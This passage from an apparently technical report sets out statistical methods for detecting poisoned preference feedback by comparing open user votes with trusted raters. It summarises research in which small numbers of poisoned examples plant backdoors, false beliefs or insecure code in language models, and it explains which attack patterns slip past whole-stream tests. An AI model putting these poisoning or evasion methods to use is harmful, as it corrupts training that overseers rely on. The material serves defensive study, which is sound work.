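
Ties are easier to handle on the log-odds scale. Many voting pages let people call a tie, and if ties become more common, the short answer's share of all votes can fall even though the log-odds of a short-answer win against a long-answer win stay the same. Boussim extends the method to any number of outcomes by assuming that the log-odds of every pair of outcomes would shift by the same amount in both groups.

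### Why two separate significance tests are not enough

Testing each stream separately, and inferring an attack if only the open shift is statistically significant, is not a reliable substitute for testing D. The two methods agree in the running example, where the open shift has a z of 27 and the trusted shift a z of 0.6. With 400 trusted comparisons, the separate tests would still indicate an attack, but the test of D is inconclusive.

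The shortcut can mistake drift for an attack. Suppose there is no attack, but a change in honest tastes raises the win rate by 3 points in both streams. With 100,000 comparisons per window, the open shift will practically always be significant. With 2,000 trusted comparisons, the trusted shift has a standard error of 1.6 points and will miss significance about 52% of the time. The shortcut would raise a false alarm in each of those cases. With 400 trusted comparisons, it would do so about 86% of the time. A test of D would raise a false alarm in 5% of cases with either sample size.

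The shortcut can also miss attacks. If the open win rate rises by 10 points and the trusted one by 4, D is 6 points and its z is 3.8, a significant difference. But with the original sample sizes, both shifts are also significant, so a developer using the shortcut would conclude that tastes had changed.

The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* explains the error with two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 and the other an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first is significant. The difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant.

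Trained researchers often make this mistake. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which researchers might have been tempted to make it. In 78 of these, the researchers tested the difference correctly. In the other 79, they compared significance levels instead at least once. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the correct test would have supported the claim in about a third of the faulty cases, but thought the error might have had serious consequences in the rest.

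Wickelmaier's example has the same four-number structure as differential shift testing. Costa and colleagues asked whether the wording of a choice sways people less when they read it in a foreign language. In their first study, participants reading in their native language chose the sure option 42 times out of 62 when the problem described gains and 21 times out of 62 when it described losses. In the foreign language, the counts were 41 of 61 and 31 of 62. Costa and colleagues concluded that wording had a smaller effect in the foreign language because the effect was clearly significant in the native language and borderline in the foreign one. The ratio of odds ratios was 2.0, but its 95% interval ran from 0.70 to 5.72, so this study did not establish that the effects differed. Costa and colleagues later found a significant difference when they pooled five studies, so their original claim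 may have been true even though their first comparison could not support it.

### Showing that the streams moved alike

A D that is not significantly different from zero does not show that tastes have changed. For example, the D of 5 points was not significant with 400 trusted comparisons, but that is not evidence of honest drift. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) warns that researchers often treat a nonsignificant result as proof that an effect is absent.

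A verdict of drift therefore needs its own test. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest differential shift too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true D lies at or beyond the margin in either direction. To reject it with a 3-point margin, one one-sided test must show that D is above −3 points and another that D is below +3 points, each with a 5% error rate.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes an easier check that gives the same result, which is whether the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. The chance of wrongly declaring the streams equivalent is still at most 5%, since the true D cannot be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

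With 2,000 trusted comparisons per window, an observed D of exactly 0 has a 90% interval of about ±2.6 points, which fits within a 3-point margin, but an observed D of 0.5 points would fail. With 400 comparisons, the interval is about ±5.8 points, so no result could pass.

| Trusted comparisons per window | Observed D | 95% interval (is D different from 0?) | 90% interval (is D within 3 points?) | Verdict |
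|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.4 to 7.6 | The streams diverged |
| 400 | 5 | −1.9 to 11.9 | −0.8 to 10.8 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 0 | −3.1 to 3.1 | −2.6 to 2.6 | The streams moved alike, to within 3 points |
| 400 | 0 | −6.9 to 6.9 | −5.8 to 5.8 | Undecided |

With enough data, both tests can succeed at once. For example, if D is 1 point with a standard error of 0.4, the streams have diverged, but by less than the margin. The developer can then report a real difference that is too small to act on.

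The margin should depend on how much corruption the developer can tolerate. If the honest win rate is 50%, false votes that all favour one side shift it by 3 points when they make up 6% of the open stream. A stream of 100,000 votes could therefore pass the test with a 3-point margin while containing up to 6,000 false votes. When no margin is easy to justify, *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (Dette and Schumann, 2023) suggests reporting the smallest margin that the data would pass. In the table, that margin is about 2.6 points for the third row and 7.6 for the first.

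Equivalence alone does not establish drift, because two streams whose win rates had not changed would pass too. The developer also needs to show that the win rates changed. An open shift of 6 points with a D near 0 would show this, but an open shift of half a point might be too small to matter.

### What each pattern can mean

The size and direction of the shifts narrow down the possible causes, but each pattern still has several. In the table below, a stream "moves" if it shifts by more than the developer's margin, and D counts as near 0 if it is within that margin of 0.

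| Pattern | D | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stream moves | Near 0 | Tastes are steady and there is no attack. An attack ran at the same strength in both windows. An attack is too small to detect or affects only a few prompts. Tastes moved in opposite directions on different topics. False votes cancelled a genuine shift in both streams, or one that occurred only among open users. |
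| Both move alike | Near 0 | Tastes drifted. New prompts or a model update changed what both groups were judging. An attacker cast the same share of votes in both streams. Trusted raters' tastes drifted further than open users' did, and false open votes made up the difference. |
| Only the open stream moves | Same sign as the open shift | False votes entered the open stream. Tastes changed only among open users, perhaps because newcomers joined. The open material changed while trusted raters judged old material. Tastes drifted in both groups, but false votes, careless votes or reliance on a chatbot kept the trusted win rate flat. |
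| Only the trusted stream moves | Opposite sign to the trusted shift | False open votes hid real drift. Tastes changed only among trusted raters, perhaps through practice or dropout. New guidelines or an updated chatbot changed the trusted votes. An attacker entered only the trusted stream. A change in the open material offset real drift. |
| Both move by different amounts | Clearly above or below 0 | Tastes drifted, and false open votes exaggerated, weakened or reversed the change. Honest tastes drifted at different speeds. Careless votes diluted the same drift more in one stream. The material changed more in one stream. An attacker cast different shares of the two streams' votes. The drift was equal in log-odds but not in percentage points. |

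The running example fits two of these rows because the trusted shift of 1 point has a 90% interval from −1.6 to 3.6 points, which extends beyond a 3-point margin. The developer can show that the streams diverged, but not whether the trusted stream stayed the same or shifted by a smaller amount.

The fourth row is the easiest to overlook because the open win rate, which developers usually watch, doesn't change. Suppose honest tastes move 5 points towards short answers in both groups. The trusted win rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the honest open win rate from 52% to 57%. An attacker who wants the assistant to keep giving long answers casts just under 9% of the later open votes, all against short answers, and brings the open win rate back to 52%. D is then −5 points, with a z of about −3.1. A developer who tests only for positive values of D, or who runs the test only after the open win rate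 has jumped, would miss this attack.

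## Finding a shift that is confined to a few prompts

An attacker may want to change only what an assistant says about one company, one drug or one piece of code. The running example compares one overall win rate per stream, and a narrow attack can leave that rate almost unchanged. To find such an attack, the developer has to look for a large shift in a small part of the feedback, without flagging every part that shifts by chance.

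### How far a few false votes move an average

If false votes make up a share e of the open votes and none enter the trusted stream, they can raise an honest win rate p by at most e(1 − p), as in the earlier formula for D. When honest voters are evenly divided, 1% false votes can raise the win rate by at most half a point. An attacker who could alter stored votes could raise it by e, by changing a share e of all votes from losses to wins.

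In the running example, D has a standard error of 1.6 points and must be about 3.1 points from zero to be significant. An attacker could cast 6% of the later open votes and still escape detection about half the time. Those votes may also shift D by far less than they could, because false votes about one drug need not favour short answers over long ones. The win rate of short answers may not move at all.

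An attacker's votes are much easier to detect in the slice of feedback where they are concentrated. A slice is any subset of the feedback, such as one topic, one kind of prompt or one pair of models. If an attacker casts 100 of the stream's 100,000 votes, those votes move an overall win rate of 50% by at most 0.05 percentage points. If all 100 fall in a slice of 500 votes, they make up 20% of it and can move its win rate by 10 points.

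### How little poisoned feedback can change a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only choose prompts and rate the model's answers. The team mixed simulated malicious ratings with a public dataset of ordinary feedback, then used the mixture to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, mainly with KTO, an algorithm that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The attacks tried to make the model accept claims about imaginary things, repeat false financial news or write insecure code.

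The attacks' success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In the financial news experiment, the model chose a false statement over a sound one 34% of the time without poisoning, and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most honest feedback concerns other matters and does not counteract them. The attacks barely changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge, so that test would not have exposed them.

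The effects were much weaker for invented facts and fake news when the model answered in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 training examples, it went back to its original answers even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to override facts it has learned. The figures they report under DPO are much lower, at 11% for forced choices and 5% for open-ended answers, although they call the results comparable.

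*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap under DPO. In a tenth of the training pairs, the chosen response expressed a negative view of AI and the rejected one did not. After training, one model preferred the negative response in 99.6% of those pairs, up from 1.3%, but it expressed the view only to a limited extent in open-ended answers. A model can learn to prefer one response over another without becoming likely to write the preferred one.

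Other attackers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Under DPO, reversing 2% of the preference pairs was enough for one small model. Reversing 1% or less was enough if the attacker had also poisoned about 22 examples in an earlier stage of training. Models trained through a separate reward model were harder to attack. Reversing 5% of the pairs had little effect by itself but worked when combined with earlier poisoning. A developer who assesses the feedback stage alone could therefore underestimate the danger.

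By 2024, researchers had found that small amounts of poisoned data could be effective. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs that favoured answers mentioning a chosen company or group in a chosen tone. *SAFER* (2025) summarises other experiments from 2024, in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor through DPO and reversing 0.3% of the labels manipulated a reward model. The table shows the largest shift that each of several attacks could cause in a 50% win rate.

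| Attack | Poisoned preference data | Result | Largest shift in the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| False financial news, KTO | 100 examples added to 10,000 | False statement chosen 73% of the time, up from 34% | 0.5 points |
| Favoured company or group, large dataset | 3,500 pairs added to 349,000 | Reward model preferred the attacker's content 90% of the time, up from 65% | 0.5 points |
| Favoured company or group, smaller dataset | 2,000 pairs added to 44,000 | Reward model preferred the attacker's content 88% of the time, up from 22% | 2.2 points |
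| Backdoor, DPO only | 2% of pairs reversed | Backdoor worked in every test | 2 points |
| Backdoor, DPO and an earlier stage | 1% of pairs reversed, or fewer | Backdoor worked in nearly every test | 1 point |

All of these shifts are below the 3.1 points that D must reach in the running example. A test of the whole stream would usually miss attacks of this size, including some that changed a model's behaviour almost completely in the situations the attacker targeted.

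It is less clear whether an attacker needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with 250 documents in models of different sizes, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), an attack that used 100 poisoned examples to extract private training data stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. Neither study used preference data.

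A mathematical analysis of preference data gives a contrasting result. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants a model's overall behaviour to match a target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) notes that the number of pairs such an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. The two sets of results are compatible if honest votes counter an attack only when they bear on the same question. To change the model's behaviour everywhere, an attacker would then have to outweigh all the honest votes, but there may be only a few on an obscure topic.

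The effect also depends on which votes are changed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that swapping 16% of preference labels at random halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in one reward model, while another model required 33%. Swapping the 30% of labels that were the closest calls nearly eliminated the gap, but swapping the 30% that were the clearest cases left it largely intact. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) started with an attack that swapped 5% of labels to make answers longer, then reduced the number of swaps by 8% to 30%. The answers still became longer, though in some models the increase was smaller.

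Model rankings based on votes can be even more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, chosen for their influence, changed which model came first.

Wu also found that randomly swapping 10% of labels reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, which few developers would notice. Statistical tests detected the swaps, but they required several trained models or a clean reference, which developers usually lack. A trusted stream can serve as that reference if the developer compares it with the open stream in enough places.

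### Testing many win rates at once

Squaring each topic's shift before adding them up keeps a rise in one topic from cancelling a fall in another, as it could in an average. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, built a test of whether two groups have the same preferences on this idea.

Suppose that two groups compare pairs drawn from d items. Let p be the probability that the first item of a pair wins in one group, and q the probability that it wins in the other. The null hypothesis is that p = q for every pair. The alternative is that the groups differ by at least some amount ε overall:

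√[ Σ (p − q)² ] / d ≥ ε.

With d items there are d² ordered pairs, so the left side is a typical difference per pair. If each group compares every pair k times, and p̂ and q̂ are the observed win rates, the test statistic simplifies to

T = (k/2) Σ [ (p̂ − q̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) − q̂(1 − q̂)/(k − 1) ].

The last two terms subtract an estimate of how much chance contributes, so T averages zero when p and q are equal. Without them, T would be large even when the groups agree. With ten comparisons per group and everyone evenly divided, p̂ and q̂ typically differ by about 22 percentage points on any one pair, and hundreds of these differences add up. When the number of comparisons varies, the full formula gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

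Rastogi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis if T is at least 11d. They prove that the test's false positive and false negative rates then sum to at most a third, provided that ε² exceeds a constant divided by kd. With more items, each pair needs fewer comparisons, so the test can detect that two groups differ even when there is too little data to identify the pairs on which they differ. To get a sharper threshold, they pool the two groups' votes on each pair, randomly reassign them to the groups and recompute T. They repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a value as large as the real one. In real data, they found that the preferences people express by rating items differ from those they express by comparing them, but they found no significant change in the relative performance of teams in four European football leagues between two seasons.

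The formula fails if a group compares a pair only once, because k − 1 is then zero. Rastogi and colleagues prove that no other test can solve this problem without assuming something about how the pairs are related. For example, both groups might be evenly divided on every pair, or the first might be evenly divided while the second is unanimous on each pair, with a favourite that varies unpredictably from pair to pair. If each group votes once per pair, the two cases look the same, because either item is equally likely to win in either group and the groups agree half the time. A second vote on each pair would reveal the difference, because members of a unanimous group always agree.

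A model such as Bradley-Terry can work with a single vote per pair. It gives each item one score that affects every comparison the item is in, so single votes on many pairs still provide plenty of information about each score. But the conclusion then depends on the model being right.

Chatbot users write their own prompts, so most pairs of responses receive a single vote. The developer can pool these votes into slices, such as all comparisons of short and long answers to questions about tax. Rastogi and colleagues point out that their results apply to any list of yes-or-no probabilities, so each entry in the sum can be the win rate of a slice.

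### From equal preferences to equal changes

Rastogi and colleagues test whether preferences are equal, but the developer needs to know whether they changed equally. If the developer applied their test to only two of the four samples, it could raise an alarm over a baseline gap or honest drift.

The same reasoning extends to four samples. For each slice, let D̂ be the observed differential shift, calculated from four win rates as before. Chance makes its square too large on average:

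E[D̂²] = D² + p₁(1 − p₁)/k₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/k₂ + p₃(1 − p₃)/k₃ + p₄(1 − p₄)/k₄.

Here E means the average over many repetitions, D is the true differential shift in the slice, and each p and k is the true win rate and the number of comparisons in one of the four samples. The developer doesn't know the true win rates, but p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) equals p(1 − p)/k on average. Let V be the sum of these four estimates for a slice. The four-sample statistic is then

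U = Σ (D̂² − V),

added up over all slices. Its average is the sum of the true D² values. This is zero if each slice shifted equally in both streams, whatever its baseline gap and however much its honest preferences drifted. Each slice needs at least two comparisons in all four samples.

Neither the threshold of 11d nor random reassignment of votes carries over, because a baseline gap or honest drift makes the four samples differ even without an attack. If the slices don't overlap and each contains plenty of votes, the standard error of U under the null hypothesis is roughly √(2ΣV²). With few or thin slices, it is safer to simulate votes from win rates that shift equally in both streams and record how large U becomes. If some people vote repeatedly, V should come from standard errors clustered by voter, because otherwise one person's many votes in a small slice can look like an attack.

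Suppose the running example's votes fall evenly into 20 topics, so each topic has 5,000 open and 100 trusted comparisons per window. Honest voters are evenly divided on every topic. The table gives the typical z for three attacks from a test of the whole stream, a separate test of each topic, and U divided by its standard error.

| Attack | False votes | Whole stream | Most affected topic | Sum of squares (U) |
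|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic shifts by 30 points | 3,000 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Ten topics rise by 10 points and ten fall by 10 | 20,000 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Every topic rises by 5 points | 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| *z needed for an alarm* | | *2.0* | *3.0* | *1.8* |

The whole-stream test is the most sensitive to an attack that moves all topics in the same direction. U is better when many topics move in different directions, and separate tests are better when the attack affects only one or two. U doesn't show where the problem is, so a developer who gets an alarm from it still has to examine the slices.

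### Testing slice by slice

The developer should define slices by the prompt, the responses or the models that wrote them, never by how people voted. Grouping votes that look suspicious and then testing whether they favour one side would raise an alarm every time. Topic and language are obvious choices, but a backdoor trigger may appear in any topic or language, so it also makes sense to group prompts that share unusual wording.

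Testing many slices will produce some false alarms by chance. If a developer tests 200 slices at a false alarm rate of 5%, about ten will raise an alarm even when there is no attack. If the slices are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is over 99.9%. Small slices are especially troublesome. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which is about finding the parts of a dataset where a model performs badly, warns that many small slices will look bad by chance.

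The usual corrections use the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 200 slices, each p-value must be below 0.025% instead of 5%, which requires a z of about 3.7. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but the test will miss many real shifts.

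The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the **false discovery rate**, the average share of flagged slices that are false alarms, at or below 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 1 × 0.025%, the second with 2 × 0.025%, and so on. The developer finds the last p-value that is within its limit, then flags that slice and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.4%, and all the others exceed their limits. The procedure flags the first four slices, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

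A third method, alpha-investing, gives the developer a budget of permitted error. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery restores some, so the method works best if the developer tests the most suspicious slices first. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* cites this ability to exploit test order as alpha-investing's advantage over Benjamini-Hochberg.

Controlling the false discovery rate is reasonable when choosing slices to investigate, because a few wasted investigations do little harm. A Bonferroni correction is more suitable if the developer intends to act on a single flagged slice without further checks.

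Neither method solves the problems of slices that overlap or differ in size. A question about French tax law might belong to three slices, whose results will tend to be correlated. Bonferroni remains valid, but the standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg covers only some kinds of dependence. *FreaAI* (2021), also on slicing, identifies overlap as an open issue and adds that selecting by low p-values favours larger slices. That suits its purpose, because a fault in a large slice usually matters more to a model's overall performance. But an attacker is more likely to choose a small slice, where a few votes have a large effect.

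### Letting the open stream choose where to look

No correction can make up for having too few trusted votes in each slice. If the running example's 2,000 trusted comparisons per window fall evenly into 200 slices, each slice gets ten. The standard error of D within a slice is then about 23 points, so a shift of 30 points would typically have a z of only 1.3.

The open stream has 500 votes per slice, enough to suggest where the trusted raters should look. Before the two-step search, the developer randomly divides the open voters into a search half and a test half, so that all of one person's votes go into the same half.

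1. In the search half, the developer calculates how far each slice's open win rate shifted and subtracts the shift of the open stream as a whole. This removes any drift common to all slices. The ten slices with the largest remaining shifts, in either direction, go on to the second step.
2. In those ten slices, the developer compares the test half of the open votes with trusted votes and calculates D. Only ten tests now need correcting for, so a z of about 2.8 is enough under Bonferroni.

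The first step does not need a strict false alarm rate, because the second step can reject slices that moved by chance or through honest drift. For example, if a news story changes everyone's view of a drug, the slice will pass the first step, but D will be near zero in the second.

With 200 trusted comparisons per window in each chosen slice, the standard error of D falls from 23 points to about 6.7. A shift of 30 points then has a typical z of 4.5, well above the threshold.

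Smaller attacks may still go undetected. If an attacker casts 100 of the 500 later votes in a slice, the 10-point shift will put that slice in the top ten only about 60% of the time. Even then, the second step will confirm it only about one time in ten at these sample sizes. A narrower slice around the attack would show a larger shift, such as 40 points if it contained the 100 false votes and only 25 honest ones, but it would usually have few earlier votes for comparison.

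A developer who chooses slices by their open shift will also miss attacks that hold the open win rate constant while honest preferences change. The developer can guard against this by using part of the trusted budget on slices chosen at random.

### Why the largest shift is usually too large

The first mistake is to measure the attack by the same shift that led the developer to pick the slice. In the search half, each slice has 250 open votes per window, so its shift has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With no attack and no drift, the largest rise among 200 slices will typically be about 12 points. A developer who picks that slice and subtracts a trusted shift of zero will report a D of 12 points that is entirely noise.

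Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Effects chosen for being large tend to be overestimates (*MUSE*, 2025). Technology companies are familiar with the problem because they use the same experiment to decide whether to launch a feature and to estimate its benefit. The bias typically grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2026).

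Separate test votes remove the bias from the first step only if they are separate in both windows. If the developer picks a slice using March and April votes and then compares March with May, the slice may have qualified partly because its March win rate was low by chance. The same low figure would then inflate the second estimate. The developer should therefore divide both the March and April votes before the search.

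The second step also selects for large estimates. With a standard error of 6.7 points and a required z of 2.8, only slices with an estimated D of at least 19 points will be confirmed. If the true D is 10 points, every confirmed estimate will be nearly double that or more, and a developer who converts it into a poisoned fraction will overstate the number of false votes. One remedy is to collect another batch of votes solely to measure the size of the shift. Another is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards values that earlier tests made plausible, with noisy estimates moving the most.

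### When a slice has no earlier trusted votes

The second trap is having too few trusted comparisons from the earlier window. Once the search has picked ten slices, the developer can collect 200 new trusted comparisons in each, but the earlier broad trusted sample may include only ten per slice. The standard error of D would then be about 17 points, no matter how many trusted votes the developer collected afterwards.

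Waiting for another window does not solve the problem, because an attack that continues at the same strength cancels out of D.

The developer can instead estimate the baseline gap from other data. Suppose the open win rate in a flagged slice is now 70% and the trusted win rate is 55%. The streams differed by 2 points overall before the suspected attack. If the same gap applied in this slice, the estimated differential shift is 15 − 2 = 13 points. With 250 open and 200 trusted votes, the sampling error is about 4.6 points.

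However, baseline gaps vary from slice to slice. The developer can estimate this variation from slices that do have enough earlier votes, subtracting the part due to chance as in the formula for U. If the true gaps typically differ from the average by 4 points, the combined standard error is √(4.6² + 4²), or about 6.1 points, and z is 2.1. That would be significant for a slice chosen in advance, but not for one picked by searching through ten. If the gaps typically differ by 10 points, z is only 1.2. The calculation also assumes that the flagged slice resembles the others, which is doubtful for a specialist topic on which trusted raters and the public may have disagreed all along.

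It is more reliable to collect earlier votes where they are most likely to be needed. The developer can list the slices where an attack would do the most harm, such as medical advice, computer security, elections and the company's own products, and reserve some trusted comparisons for them in every window. The developer can then draw the rest of the trusted sample at random from the stream.

If a slice is about something new, neither stream will have earlier votes on it, so there will be no shift to measure. This would happen if an attacker invented a fact, as in some of the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. The developer then has to ask trusted raters which answer is correct, instead of how their preferences have changed. Without any record of earlier votes, a programmer can recognise insecure code, and someone with time to check sources can reject a false report about the stock market.

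## How many trusted comparisons are needed

The number of trusted comparisons largely determines how small an attack the test can detect. A developer should calculate the number needed before collecting votes, because a test with too few comparisons will usually detect nothing whether or not there is an attack.

### The minimum detectable shift

The minimum detectable shift is the smallest true differential shift that a test of a given size will detect 80% of the time.

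It is larger than the shift needed for significance. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test raises an alarm when the observed D is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true D were exactly that size, chance would leave the observed value short of the threshold half the time. For 80% of observed values to pass it, the true D must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

minimum detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE(D) = 2.80 × SE(D).

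When the open stream is very large, almost all the noise comes from the two trusted win rates. If both are near 50% and each comes from n comparisons, each has a variance of 0.25/n. SE(D) is then √(0.5/n), and

minimum detectable shift ≈ 1.98 / √n.

The last column of the table gives the poisoned fraction that would cause such a shift if honest voters were evenly divided and every false vote favoured the same side.

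| Trusted comparisons per window | Minimum detectable shift | Poisoned fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.9 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4.4 points | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 4% |
| 40,000 | 1.0 point | 2% |

Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many comparisons. Some of the narrow attacks described earlier could move the whole stream by at most 0.5 points. Detecting a shift that small would take about 157,000 trusted comparisons per window, even with unlimited open votes.

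To plan a test, the developer can rearrange the formula as n = 3.92 / shift², with the shift written as a fraction. Detecting a shift of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 comparisons per window at 80% power, and about 34% more at 90% power. An even split between wins and losses requires the most comparisons. At a win rate of 80%, the constant in the original formula falls from 1.98 to 1.58.

Measuring a differential shift takes more comparisons than checking whether one response beats another. For the simpler check, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a requirement of about 2.63/δ² votes for 90% power, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A response with a true win rate of 56% would need about 731 votes. A differential shift of the same 6 points would need about 1,460 trusted comparisons in each of two windows, or four times as many in total. Lee found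 that even the simpler check is often inconclusive. On Chatbot Arena, a tenth of the well-sampled model pairs had win rates within about 8 points of an even split, and detecting a gap that small takes roughly 400 votes or more.

### Why more open votes barely help

If the open stream has N comparisons per window, the formula becomes

minimum detectable shift ≈ 1.98 × √(1/n + 1/N).

The smaller sample contributes most of the sum. With 2,000 trusted comparisons, the minimum detectable shift is 6.3 points when the open stream also has 2,000, 4.9 points when it has 10,000 and 4.5 points when it has 100,000, as in the running example. Going from 100,000 open votes to an unlimited number would lower it to 4.4 points, and the developer could get the same improvement by collecting 41 more trusted comparisons per window.

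In the report's first example, the test had only a 57% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,860 trusted comparisons per window instead of 1,000. Adding open votes alone could not raise it that far, no matter how many were added.

### Confirming that the streams moved alike

Concluding that a shift is drift takes a larger sample than raising an alarm for a difference of the same size. The 90% interval for D must fit within the chosen margin, and it extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate. If the true D is zero, the estimate will fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. An 80% chance of a drift verdict therefore requires a margin of at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors on each side of zero.

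Confirming equal drift within a margin of 3 points takes about 4,760 trusted comparisons per window when the open stream is very large, and about 5,000 with the running example's 100,000 open votes. With only the 2,000 trusted comparisons in that example, the test would confirm equal drift about 18% of the time, even if the two streams had moved identically.

These figures assume that honest tastes drift equally in the two streams. If they had moved apart by 1 point, the developer would need about 7,700 trusted comparisons, because the estimate would be expected to fall closer to one end of the margin. A developer who can collect only 2,000 can expect to detect moderate attacks but rarely to rule them out.

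### Small slices with large shifts

Detecting an attack confined to one slice can take very few trusted comparisons. Suppose a slice receives 50 honest votes per window, split evenly between two sides, and an attacker adds 100 votes for one side in the later window. That side then wins 125 of the 150 votes, so its win rate rises from 50% to 83%.

Detecting this 33-point shift 80% of the time requires the standard error of D to be at most 33.3/2.80, or 11.9 points, which is a variance of 0.0142. A win rate's variance is at most 0.25 divided by the number of votes, so the open votes contribute at most 0.25/50 + 0.25/150 = 0.0067. That leaves 0.0075 for the trusted votes, which requires 0.5/0.0075, or about 67, trusted comparisons per window. In a stream of 100,000 votes, the same 100 votes would move the win rate by at most 0.05 points. No number of trusted comparisons would reliably detect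 that, because chance variation in the open votes alone limits the test to shifts of about 0.6 points or more.

Extra open votes would help in a slice this small. With an unlimited number, 35 trusted comparisons would be enough. With only 50 open votes in the earlier window and 150 in the later one, no number of trusted comparisons would reliably reveal a shift of less than about 23 points.

Testing many slices requires more trusted comparisons in each one. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 slices, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. Each slice then needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons, which is the square of (3.66 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84). The next table assumes plenty of open votes.

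| True shift in the slice | One slice tested | Ten slices tested | 200 slices tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 per slice | 2,660 per slice | 4,060 per slice |
| 10 points | 390 per slice | 670 per slice | 1,010 per slice |
| 30 points | 44 per slice | 74 per slice | 113 per slice |

Testing more slices takes more trusted comparisons mainly because each slice needs its own sample. The stricter threshold adds less. Looking for a 10-point shift in all 200 slices would take about 203,000 trusted comparisons per window, compared with about 6,700 for ten slices.

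The factor of 2.6 is too low when open votes are also scarce. In the slice with 50 honest votes, correcting for ten slices raises the number of trusted comparisons needed from 67 to about 300. With a correction for 200 slices, even unlimited trusted comparisons would detect the attack only about two thirds of the time. These formulas all rely on a normal approximation that is rough at such small numbers, so the developer should check the power by simulating votes.

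In Lee's analysis, when a difference is spread fairly evenly over many kinds of prompt, no way of dividing the trusted budget does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs. A first round of screening helps only when the difference is concentrated in a few kinds. This supports the earlier suggestion to divide the budget between chosen slices and random sampling.

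### Many categories at once

Feedback may fall into thousands of categories instead of two, for example if the developer records which type of answer each voter preferred. Computer scientists use the term "closeness testing" for deciding whether two such samples come from the same distribution. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2018) works out how large the smaller sample must be, given the size of the larger one.

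Let c be the number of categories, N the size of the open sample and n the size of the trusted one. Let ε be the difference to detect, found by taking the gap between the two streams' shares in each category and adding up the gaps without their signs. Up to a constant factor, the trusted sample must be at least

n ≈ max { c / (√N × ε²), √c / ε² }.

A sample of this order is enough to tell, at least two thirds of the time, whether two distributions are identical or differ by ε. Bhattacharya and Valiant also prove that no test can do this with a substantially smaller sample in the worst case. The result applies when N is at least c^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and ε is greater than c^(−1/12).

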